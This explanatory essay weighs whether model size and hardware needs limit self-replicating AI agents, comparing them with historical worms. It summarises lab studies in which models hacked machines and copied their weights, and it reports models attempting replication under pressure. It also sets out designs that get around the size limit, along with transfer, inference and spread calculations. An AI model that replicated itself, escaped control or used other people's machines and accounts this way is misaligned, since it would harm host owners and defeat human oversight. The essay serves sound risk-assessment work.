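# Model size and computing needs as limits on self-replicating AI agents, compared with small computer worms

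## What a worm needs from a computer and what an AI agent needs

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003, was only 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph. An AI agent that spread in the same way would need a language model to do its reasoning. The largest language models take up hundreds of gigabytes, several hundred million times the size of Slammer, and run on expensive chips. Some security specialists see this difference as a reason not to worry much, for now, about AI agents that copy themselves. Other researchers built such agents in laboratories in 2026, and their results are relevant to how much protection the difference gives.

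### What has to travel

A host is any computer or device that a worm or an agent runs on or tries to reach, such as a server, an office PC, a home router or a television box. A worm needs only a flaw that lets it in, a network connection, and a little memory and processor time. It needs so little because its author worked out in advance how to break in and gave it a fixed set of exploits, pieces of code that each use a particular flaw. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that such a worm stops spreading once people patch that finite set of flaws. It can do a lot of damage before then. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days through a flaw for which a patch had existed for months.

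An AI agent still has to work out what to do when it reaches a new machine, so it needs a model to do this with. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, divides a copy of an agent into the weights, the harness and the prompt. The weights are the model itself, stored as a file of numbers called parameters. Training sets the values of these numbers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates each next token from its very large collection of parameters. The harness is ordinary software that lets the model run commands and keep notes, and the prompt is the written instruction that sets the agent's task.

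Model weights make up nearly all of an AI agent's size. The largest model that Palisade's researchers got to copy itself, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters and a weights file of about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, called quantisation, though this reduces its quality somewhat.

Many computers have 119 gigabytes of free disk space, but far fewer can make use of a model file that size. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory, close to processors that can do an enormous amount of arithmetic. A chip that offers both is called an accelerator and is usually a GPU, a type of processor first developed for graphics. Palisade's researchers ran the 122-billion-parameter model on two data-centre accelerators with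 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 27-billion-parameter model needed one. Ordinary processors can also run small models, but more slowly, and whether an agent could rely on them depends largely on how small the model is and how slowly it runs.

Whether an agent can copy its own model also depends on who holds the weights. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The developers of Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own servers and give users access over the internet, so an agent running on one of these models would have to steal the weights to copy them. When Palisade's researchers put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through the same test, the agents broke into the target and set up a copy of Qwen there. These runs don't count as self-replication if the term means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Air and colleagues use them as evidence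 of how well a stronger model does the work, to estimate what open-weight models will manage later.

An agent's large model gives it a flexibility that a worm lacks. The agent that Guan and colleagues built works out an attack for each machine it meets, so patching one flaw closes only one way in. A worm's spread was limited by the number of machines with the flaw it was written for, whereas an agent can use many flaws but is limited by the number of machines that can support it. This flexibility also slows the agent down. In the experiment, it took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine test network, which Guan and colleagues attributed to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. Faster copying would not have reduced that time much.

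### The argument from size

The case for thinking that size keeps AI agents from spreading like worms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To replicate, an agent must copy its weights to each new host.
2. Few hosts have the memory and the accelerators to run those weights.
3. Copying so much data is slow, and anyone who monitors the network can see it.
4. So AI agents cannot spread as worms did.

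Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, commented on the Palisade experiment in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He said that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm across a network, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because of the resources it needs.

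The people who build replicating agents agree with him on a fair amount of this. Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. Guan and colleagues say that the most advanced models need too much computing power for malware that has to work without a model provider, so they chose a model that fits on one GPU. There is little dispute, then, about the largest models. The disagreement is about whether a model small enough to spread between machines is also good enough at breaking into them and setting itself up there.

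Premise 3 is less well supported. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that the transfers are visible, but reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. A 119-gigabyte transfer to a desktop PC on a hospital's office network would look odd, but the PC could not have run the model anyway. The machines that can run it tend to be in places where people routinely move models. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, so any estimate of how often a defender would notice is a guess.

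Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. That is very slow for a worm, but much less than the ten days a typical organisation takes to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant cited by Air and colleagues.

Premises 2 and 3 limit different things. A shortage of suitable hosts limits the number of copies, even if nobody intervenes. Slow copying only delays the spread, which helps only if someone uses the extra time. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, research from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that if an agent spread across cheap household devices, the number of infected hosts might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, provided that nobody interfered and enough hosts remained.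 An agent could spread far more slowly than the fastest worms and still infect as many hosts, so the conclusion that agents cannot spread "as worms did" is unclear without specifying speed or numbers.

### Why the answer matters

An AI agent might begin copying itself because somebody released it or because its developers lost control of it. If the argument from size holds, the copies would be confined to a limited set of well-equipped machines, most of them with owners who pay for the electricity and want to use the GPUs themselves. Defenders could find many of the copies and study how they got there. The incident would be bad, but small enough that people could learn from it and change their practices before a more capable agent appeared.

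If the argument is wrong, the first serious case could be much harder to undo. Zhou and Freeman note that an agent running on ordinary household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central off switch.

Hardware limits on self-replication also matter more now because company policies have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish rules for when a dangerous ability in a model calls for extra safeguards, and earlier versions of both sets of rules tracked autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a developer is now less likely to hold a model back because it can replicate itself.

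Even if the argument is sound, the protection is temporary, because it depends on the size of capable models and the hardware in ordinary machines, and both are changing. People can learn from a small early failure only if it happens while the limit still holds and somebody notices it.

### Four ways to arrange an agent

The premises describe an agent that takes a large model with it to every computer it spreads to. Other designs are possible, and each avoids the argument at a different step.

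An agent can copy its weights to every host, as in the Palisade experiment. This leaves premise 1 in place, but using a smaller model weakens premises 2 and 3, since a smaller file copies faster and runs on more machines. The agent can also get the weights from somewhere other than the previous host. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, though the researchers had not suggested this. That changes where the traffic comes from, but the new host still has to store and run the whole model. Zhou and Freeman challenge premise 2 most strongly. They argue that expensive accelerators are not strictly necessary, and report that a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. But this is only one step in replication, and they found that models of up to 30 billion parameters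 still make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps in sequence.

The agent can also run its model on a few infected hosts and place small programs on the rest. Guan and colleagues designed an agent that installs the model when it captures a machine with a GPU. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to that machine and act on the answers. Premise 1 is then false, because most hosts never receive any weights. Premise 2 may still be true but matter much less, since a few capable machines can serve a whole network of cameras and office PCs. However, if defenders cleaned up every GPU host at once, the remaining copies would have no model to query.

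A third possibility is for the agent to call a model on someone else's service, perhaps through a stolen account. The agent then doesn't have to copy any weights, and any device with an internet connection can host it, so premise 1 fails completely, and the other two fail as a result. But the agent now depends on the company that runs the service, which can refuse requests, limit their number or close the account. Guan and colleagues avoided commercial services in their design because a vendor can monitor and revoke access. The limits are now the provider's vigilance and the supply of working accounts, rather than hardware.

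Finally, an AI might write an ordinary small worm without copying itself to other machines. The three premises and the conclusion can all still be true, but they offer no protection against such a worm. The difficulty here is the skill needed to write it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report by Halstead and Righetti for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action from the user, and let an attacker run code remotely with high privileges. If AI makes such exploits easier to produce, the resulting worm can still be as small as earlier worms.

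### Ability, inclination and reach

News coverage of self-replicating AI often conflates whether a model can replicate, whether it would try to, and how far it would spread if it did. Evidence about one of these questions is little help in answering the others.

The evidence on whether AI models can replicate themselves changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered separate tests of the skills needed for self-replication. The leading models did well at tasks such as navigating websites that rent out computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute cautioned that success on every test would not guarantee that a model could complete the whole process. Five months later, Air and colleagues got open-weight models to complete it against deliberately easy targets. Size matters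 here because models that fit on modest hardware are generally less able than those that do not.

A model's size tells us rather little about whether it will try to replicate. Palisade's researchers told their agents to replicate, so their success rates don't measure what a model would do unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations as of December 2025. They also describe experiments from 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models attempted to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. A person can also tell an agent to replicate. An agent released by a criminal faces the same shortage of GPUs as one that escaped by itself, though the criminal can at least choose a model that is easy to copy and run on other machines.

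Size matters most for how far an agent can spread, but the experiments provide the least evidence about this. Palisade's researchers gave each agent the address of its target and did not test whether it could find targets itself. They suspect that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues' agent copied itself to 62% of its test network on average, but the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no antivirus software. Estimating how far an agent would spread in the real world requires other evidence, starting with what happened to the worms that got out onto real networks.

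## How size and compatibility shaped past worms

Most well-known worms were small, although WannaCry took up several megabytes. Each depended on a particular product, and often on a particular version or processor, so most of the machines it tried to infect were the wrong kind. People who compare AI agents with worms often overlook this and assume that worms were tiny and could run on any computer.

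Researchers measured some outbreaks much better than others. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) analyzes three reconstructions of the code of the Morris worm, which disrupted the internet for days in 1988. It describes precisely which machines the worm could infect, but puts their number only at "thousands". *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) count the machines that sent a worm's probes to monitored blocks of internet addresses. This works because both worms picked addresses at random, so every large block received a share of the probes. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) applies the same method to Mirai, which took over household devices and used them to flood websites with traffic.

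Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) uses a different kind of record, a count of the machines that contacted a web domain one of the company's researchers had registered. The domain turned out to be a kill switch, and any copy of WannaCry that could reach it stopped. The record for NotPetya is the weakest and comes mostly from reports sent back by Microsoft's software.

| Worm | Code | Hosts infected | Speed | What it could infect |
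|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About 40 routines, in two builds | Several thousand | Across the United States within hours | Sun 3 and VAX computers running BSD Unix |
| Code Red (2001) | 4 KB | 359,000 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | Unpatched Microsoft IIS web servers |
| Slammer (2003) | 376 bytes | At least 75,000 | Doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first | Microsoft SQL Server and MSDE 2000 |
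| Mirai (2016) | A separate build for each processor type | 64,500 in 20 hours; 600,000 at its peak | Doubled about every 75 minutes at first | Cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly with factory passwords |
| WannaCry (2017) | 3.7 MB | A few hundred thousand encrypted; perhaps 2 to 3 million more reached | Most of the damage within about seven hours | Unpatched Windows, almost entirely Windows 7 |
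| NotPetya (2017) | About 333 KB (the software update that delivered it) | Fewer than 20,000 | 65 countries on the first day | Windows PCs, mostly Windows 7, on internal networks |

### No worm ran everywhere

The Morris worm could infect only two types of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines, and only if they ran a branch of the Unix operating system called BSD. A program compiled for one type of processor does not run on another, so the worm brought a separate build for each type of machine and tried them in turn, as Spafford describes. It put hosts of any other type on a list of machines it could not infect. One of its attacks worked on a VAX but only crashed the targeted program on a Sun.

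Spafford lists about 40 routines in the Morris worm's main program, many of them for guessing passwords or hiding. Moore, Shannon and Brown make the worm sound simpler than it was by calling it a "99 line program", but the 99 lines can only refer to the short starter program that fetched the rest.

Code Red could infect only computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software, without a patch from the previous month. It also probed many routers, modems and printers that had web pages for their settings. According to Moore and colleagues, the worm could not infect these devices, but some of them crashed or restarted when it contacted them. Slammer needed Microsoft's SQL Server database or the related desktop version, MSDE 2000, so a computer without either was safe from the worm even if its owner had never installed a patch.

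Mirai's creators went furthest in covering different kinds of machine. Cameras, video recorders and home routers use a variety of processors, so they wrote code that could be compiled for many of them. When an infected device found another that it could log in to, it reported the address to a central server. A loader program then checked what kind of system the new device had and gave it the matching build. Antonakakis and colleagues collected about a thousand samples of Mirai, and 74% of them were built for just three processor families. Besides a matching build, the original version needed a device that still accepted one of 62 common username and password pairs.

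WannaCry shows how narrow a worm's compatibility could be, even within one company's products. Microsoft (2017) found that the exploit worked only against unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and earlier systems. Kryptos Logic then tested the worm on several of those systems, all vulnerable. It infected Windows 7 after several attempts, but the testers could not reproduce an infection on Server 2008. One version of Windows XP did not become infected, and another sometimes crashed instead. These results fit data from the antivirus company Kaspersky, reported by Computerworld, which showed that 98.4% of its WannaCry detections were on Windows 7.

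The machines that a worm could infect were usually a small share of all computers, but the Morris worm and WannaCry are less clear cases. Donelan (2001), in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, repeated an informal estimate that the Morris worm had infected 10% of internet hosts in 1988. That is a large share, although the internet was tiny then. TechRadar's *WannaCry hit Windows 7 systems hardest, new research shows* reported that Windows 7 ran on 48.5% of the world's desktop computers. Most of those were not at risk, because they had the patch or because the worm had no way to reach them. BAE Systems (2017) cited a scan that found more than 1.5 million devices exposing the relevant network port to the internet. WannaCry could also spread inside a company's network from a single infected machine, so the number of machines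 it could infect may have been higher.

This weakens the support that premise 2 gives to the argument from size. Few hosts can run a large model, but few could run Slammer either, and it still disrupted airlines and cash machines. A shortage of compatible hosts is normal for a worm. A large model's hardware requirement is harder to get around, though. Mirai's operators could reach more devices by compiling it for another type of processor or adding another way to break in, but no exploit can give a camera the memory of a GPU server. An agent's host must also be vulnerable as well as powerful enough, which further reduces the number of targets, although the agent's ability to exploit many flaws makes this second restriction less severe.

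### Why Slammer's 376 bytes mattered

Data cross the internet in small units called packets. The whole Slammer worm fitted in one packet of 404 bytes, including the addressing information that every packet needs. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's database software, that single packet could infect a machine without any prior exchange of messages. An infected machine could therefore send copies of the worm to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

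Latency, the delay in waiting for replies, limited Code Red's speed, and more bandwidth does little to reduce it. The worm had to open a connection to each address before it could send its code, and most addresses answered slowly or not at all. Although it ran a hundred of these attempts in parallel, Moore and colleagues observed only about 11 probes per second from each infected machine. Slammer didn't have to wait for replies, so bandwidth was nearly its only limit. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 31,000 of its 404-byte packets per second. The fastest infected machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000, more than 300 times Code Red's rate.

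The scanning rate matters so much because random guesses nearly always miss. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so roughly one guess in 57,000 would find a victim. At 4,000 guesses per second, an infected machine would find one about every 14 seconds. The real rate was somewhat higher. In their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Part of the gap is probably because 75,000 is a minimum count.

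Slammer could not keep up this pace. After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million probes per second, and many networks had no capacity left. New copies shared connections with older ones, so each additional infection contributed less. Some networks failed altogether, which also stopped the worm from spreading through them. Even so, it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread.

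Small size was necessary for this speed but not sufficient. Code Red was also tiny, at 4 KB, but it was about a hundred times slower. Its size had little to do with its pace. The first version, which appeared on 12 July 2001, gave every infected machine the same list of addresses to try, so the copies kept attacking the same targets and the worm spread slowly. A week later, an otherwise identical version appeared in which each machine generated its own list. It infected 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

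### Larger worms spread too

WannaCry's main file was 3,723,264 bytes long, according to Melgarejo, an analyst at the security company Trend Micro. This is nearly 10,000 times the size of Slammer and about 900 times the size of Code Red. Nobody seems to have measured WannaCry's doubling time directly, but we can estimate it roughly. A kill switch halted the attack after seven hours, according to GovAI, and Kryptos Logic estimates that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines by then. Growth from one machine to 200,000 in seven hours would mean a doubling time of about 24 minutes. The attackers may well have started with more than one machine, and if they started with a thousand, the doubling time would be about 55 minutes.

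WannaCry spread about as fast as Code Red, despite its extra code. This is partly because networks had become faster in the 16 years between the two outbreaks, but the order of WannaCry's steps probably matters more. It broke into a machine first and installed its large file only if that worked. Every probe that Slammer sent contained the whole worm, so a larger Slammer would have wasted more bandwidth on every miss. WannaCry's file takes about three seconds to send on a connection of 10 megabits per second, far less than the time the worm spent looking for its next victim.

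An AI agent would be like WannaCry rather than Slammer here, because it would have no reason to send its weights to a machine before breaking in. The size of the model therefore does not slow down failed attempts, but it makes each successful one take far longer than it did for WannaCry, since a file of tens of gigabytes takes much longer than a few seconds to copy.

The number of devices infected by Mirai doubled every 75 minutes at first, about half as fast as Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the devices had weak processors and slow connections, guessing passwords often failed, and the central server that installed new copies may have been a bottleneck. File size had little to do with it. Most of the infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, compared with 1.5 megabytes per second for Slammer. An AI agent may also spread slowly through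 cheap household devices like these, since it would need them to run a model as well.

NotPetya's operators delivered it through the update service of M.E.doc, an accounting program used in Ukraine, so it did not depend on searching the internet for victims. It then spread inside the networks of the companies that had installed the update, according to Gofman (2017), a Microsoft researcher. The closest figure for its size is that of the update, which Ukrainian police put at about 333 KB, according to CERT-EU, the computer security team of the EU institutions. On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft (2017) reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered NotPetya and that it had also appeared in 64 other countries. Microsoft later put the total below 20,000, with more than 70% in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*.

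GovAI estimates that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times as much as WannaCry, although WannaCry reached many more machines. The number of hosts an agent could infect is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do, and a few thousand well-chosen machines may be enough to cause serious harm.

### What determined how far they spread

Slammer, Code Red and Mirai are the three worms with good measurements of both speed and reach, and the faster they doubled, the fewer hosts they infected. Slammer doubled in seconds and infected about 75,000 machines. Code Red doubled in 37 minutes and infected 359,000. Mirai doubled in 75 minutes and reached 600,000 at its peak. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and slowness certainly didn't help Mirai spread. Slammer's small size made it fast, but the number of vulnerable Microsoft databases in 2003 limited its reach. Mirai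 infected more hosts because there were many more badly secured cameras and routers in 2016.

Mirai's later history supports this. In September 2016 it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. At the end of November, a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and the total rose to 600,000 without any large change in the worm's size. Then Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers, other network operators apparently took action too, and by late February 2017 only about 100,000 infected devices remained. Code Red also infected fewer machines when it became active again on 1 August 2001, with about 275,000 on the first day, down from 359,000 in July. Moore and colleagues think patching probably caused the difference.

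Speed did matter when people were able to respond. Slammer had infected nearly everything it could before anybody blocked it. The Morris worm was slow enough that programmers at Berkeley published a way to stop it within 12 hours of its discovery. WannaCry was still growing when the kill switch took effect, and Kryptos Logic estimates that it went on to reach another 2 to 3 million machines without encrypting them. This estimate is uncertain because the company saw about 727,000 internet addresses in two weeks and had to guess how many machines were behind each one. But even the lower figure suggests that a delay of a few hours could have led to a larger disaster.

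Fast scanning also makes it practical to target rare hosts. Before Slammer, attackers had little interest in flaws that affected fewer than about 20,000 machines, because a random probe would almost never find one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a group of that size in under an hour. Servers with the accelerators an AI agent needs are also scarce, but an agent that can make only a few attempts per hour would need a better way to find them than random guessing.

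A worm can spread widely despite a long delay between infections. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, did nothing for a day after it infected a machine, then restarted the machine and began to spread. Moore and colleagues note that it still infected many computers, contrary to what one might expect. The delay helped hide the worm, because an administrator who checked the logs from when the machine began to misbehave would find nothing unusual. After the wait, each machine ran at least 300 attempts in parallel, so it could make up for the lost day. An agent that needs most of its host's computing power to attack one target at a time could not make up for a delay this way.

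Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which is close to the doubling times of Code Red and Mirai. If every new copy could immediately start copying itself to another suitable server, the number of copies would grow about as fast as those worms did. However, the agents already had the addresses of their targets, while Code Red and Mirai had to search for hosts. There were hundreds of thousands of hosts that the worms could infect.

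## The arithmetic of copying and running a model

Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, but could have needed days with a larger model or a slower connection. A model's number of parameters mostly determines how long it takes to copy and which machines can run it, so simple arithmetic gives rough answers to both questions.

### How much space the weights take up

A byte is 8 bits, so the size of a weights file is:

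size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation to 8 bits halves the file, and quantisation to 4 bits halves it again.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
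| A very large frontier model | 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB |

The first row is the size of the model that set up inference on most types of hardware in Zhou and Freeman's tests. Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, at 27 billion parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai lists its open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 744 billion on its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026). But the released files hold about 753 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, so the 16-bit version takes up 1.51 terabytes rather than 1.49. The figure of 5 trillion is much less certain. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports it as a supposed size for some frontier models, without a source.

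Even the smallest file in the table is about 1,200 times the size of WannaCry and 12 million times the size of Slammer.

Quantised files can be larger than their nominal bit count suggests. On a page hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs AI models for customers, a user describes running a quantised Qwen3.6-27B on four graphics cards. The weights took up about 33.5 GB in total, or roughly 10 bits per parameter, probably because people who quantise a model often leave some parts at higher precision. The user checked that the model still wrote coherent text but did not compare it with the original on any benchmark, so the loss of ability is unknown.

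### How long copying takes

Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so the time to copy a file is its size in bytes times 8, divided by the speed. A 54 GB file is 432 billion bits, which takes 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes, at 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s). At 20 megabits per second (Mb/s), it takes 6 hours.

| Weights | 20 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
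| 9 billion parameters at 4 bits (4.5 GB) | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 27 billion at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27 billion at 16 bits (54 GB) | 6 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits (744 GB) | 3.4 days | 17 hours | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 5 trillion at 8 bits (5,000 GB) | 23 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |

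These times assume that the transfer uses the whole connection. The slower of the two ends sets the speed, and home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, so 20 Mb/s is a reasonable figure for a copy sent from one home to another. Upload speed also limits how many copies a host can send. At 20 Mb/s, a host can send the 54 GB file at most four times a day, however many machines it has broken into. An agent avoids this limit if each new host downloads the weights from a public site instead.

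File size matters more on slower connections. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread through a chain of four computers, or about 54 minutes for each of the three hops. If the weights were at 16 bits and the connections ran at 1 Gb/s, copying took about 7 of those 54 minutes, and shrinking the weights to 4 bits would have saved about 5. Over a 20 Mb/s connection, the same hop would take nearly 7 hours, almost all of it copying. The 4-bit version would cut that to a little over 2 hours.

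A large file therefore delays an agent most on home connections. Data centres have faster connections and most of the machines that can run a large model. Copying time only slightly limits an agent that spreads between GPU servers, unless its model is at least as large as GLM-5.2.

### Memory and speed

A model needs memory for more than its weights. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the software saves intermediate results in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every token. The cache grows with the length of the text. In the measurement on FriendliAI's page, the user set aside about as much memory for the cache as for the weights, which was enough for about a million tokens, or about 33 kilobytes per token. At that rate, an agent that keeps a record of 100,000 tokens of commands and results would need about 3.3 GB for the cache, in addition to the weights.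 Other models need more or less per token, depending on their design.

A machine with just enough memory for the weights therefore can't run an agent for long. Some machines can't hold even a small model in memory. According to Nolan, the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested had 4 GB each, so one box could not hold the 4.5 GB file from the first table.

Memory also limits how fast a model can write. Most small models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. To produce one token, the processor has to read all of a dense model's weights from memory, and it has to read them again for the next. The maximum speed is therefore:

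tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second, is roughly 3,000 GB per second for a data-centre accelerator and 60 GB per second for an office PC. With 54 GB of weights, the accelerator can generate at most 56 tokens per second and the PC about one. Faster arithmetic would not raise these limits, because the processor would just spend more time waiting for data. Quantising the weights to 4 bits raises them to about 220 tokens per second on the accelerator and 4.4 on the PC.

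Suppose an agent has to write 100,000 tokens to break into a machine and set up a copy there. With 16-bit weights, this would take at least half an hour on the accelerator and 25 hours on the PC. The PC could receive the weights in 6 hours over a 20 Mb/s connection, so running the model would delay the next copy much more than the transfer. Slow inference is probably also the main reason Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on cheap devices, because a 4.5 GB file takes only half an hour to copy at 20 Mb/s.

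Two techniques can produce more than one token per read of the weights. In the first, a processor works on several texts at once, using the same weights for all of them. This doesn't finish any single text sooner, but it raises total output, so one accelerator can answer queries from many machines. In the second, speculative decoding, a small extra component predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass. GLM-5.2 has such a component, and Z.ai says the component's latest version increases the number of tokens accepted at a time by up to 20%. The formula is therefore a limit for one text written token by token, and a well-designed system can exceed it.

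### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. These have many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that picks a few of them to use for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the processors read about 40 GB per token instead of 744 GB.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts GLM-5.2's output speed at 103 tokens per second. By the simple formula, that takes about 4,100 GB per second of memory bandwidth, which two accelerators could supply. A dense model of the same size would need about 77,000 GB per second, or 26 accelerators, to run at that speed.

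The design doesn't reduce storage, though. The choice of experts changes from one token to the next, so all of them have to be in memory. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 needs ten accelerators with 80 GB each, before counting the cache. Keeping most of the experts on a disk and loading them when needed would remove most of the gain in speed, because disks are much slower than memory.

A mixture-of-experts model therefore suits a company that serves millions of users from its own data centre, but is a poor choice for an agent that has to copy its weights. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, so it needs less computation per token than the dense Qwen3.6-27B. However, its weights take up about 15 times as much space. Alibaba Cloud says that the 27-billion-parameter model, which is newer, beats the larger one on all major coding benchmarks. If that also holds for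 breaking into computers, a self-replicating agent would lose little by using the smaller model.

### An equation for the spread

A standard equation from the study of epidemics connects these figures to the number of hosts an agent might infect:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

The symbols mean:

- I is the number of infected hosts, and t is time, so dI/dt is the rate at which the number of infected hosts changes.
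- N is the susceptible population, which is the number of hosts that the agent could infect.
- b is the spread rate, the number of new hosts that each infected host adds per day (or other unit of time) while nearly all the others are still uninfected.
- g is the removal rate, the fraction of infected hosts that people clean up per day.

The term (1 − I/N) is the share of susceptible hosts that the agent hasn't reached yet. It starts close to 1 and shrinks as the agent spreads. Early in an outbreak it has little effect, so the number of infected hosts grows exponentially at the rate b − g. The doubling time is then 0.69 ÷ (b − g), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

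If b is greater than g, the number of infected hosts grows from a small start until it levels off at N(1 − g/b). If b is less than g, the number falls towards zero, however many susceptible hosts there are. Spread therefore depends on whether an average host infects at least one other before somebody cleans it up, so an agent that copies itself slowly can still spread if defenders are slower to remove it.

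A model's size affects all three quantities. A larger file takes longer to copy, and a larger model usually runs more slowly on the same machine, both of which lower b. But b also depends on how often an attack succeeds, so a larger model can still raise it. If a larger model takes twice as long per attempt but succeeds three times as often, b rises by half.

A larger model lowers N because fewer machines have enough memory to run it. This limits how many hosts the agent can infect far more than how fast it spreads. If the memory requirement reduces N from a million hosts to 10,000, the agent can infect at most a hundredth as many. But exponential growth from one host to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, compared with 20 for a million, so the agent would infect the entire smaller population in about two-thirds of the time.

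The effect on g is mostly indirect. A slower outbreak gives people more time to notice it, agree on what to do and remove copies while there are still few of them. Large transfers and busy accelerators may also make individual copies easier to find.

### From one host to 75,000

Reaching Slammer's total of 75,000 machines from one host takes about 16.2 doublings (2^16.2 ≈ 75,000). The last column below gives how quickly, on average, defenders would have to clean up each infected host to stop the spread. This time equals 1/b, or about 1.44 times the doubling time with no copies removed.

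| Doubling time | Basis for the figure | Time from 1 to 75,000 hosts | Clean-up time needed to stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | Slammer in its first minute | 2.3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 54 minutes | Qwen3.6-27B's average hop between servers | 14.6 hours | 78 minutes |
| 3 days | One possible value for small models on cheap devices | 49 days | 4.3 days |

Nobody could have cleaned up machines within 12 seconds, so defenders could not have stopped Slammer once it was out. Cleaning them up in an average of 78 minutes would require automatic systems on nearly every host. With 4.3 days, people could do much of the work by hand if somebody was watching the machines.

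Often nobody is watching, and Mandiant reports that a typical organisation takes about ten days to detect an intruder. Suppose that people clean up a tenth of the infected hosts each day, and that the number of infected hosts would otherwise double every three days. It would still double about every 5.3 days, reaching 75,000 after 12 weeks instead of 7. If the susceptible population were much larger than 75,000, the outbreak would level off with about 57% of that population infected.

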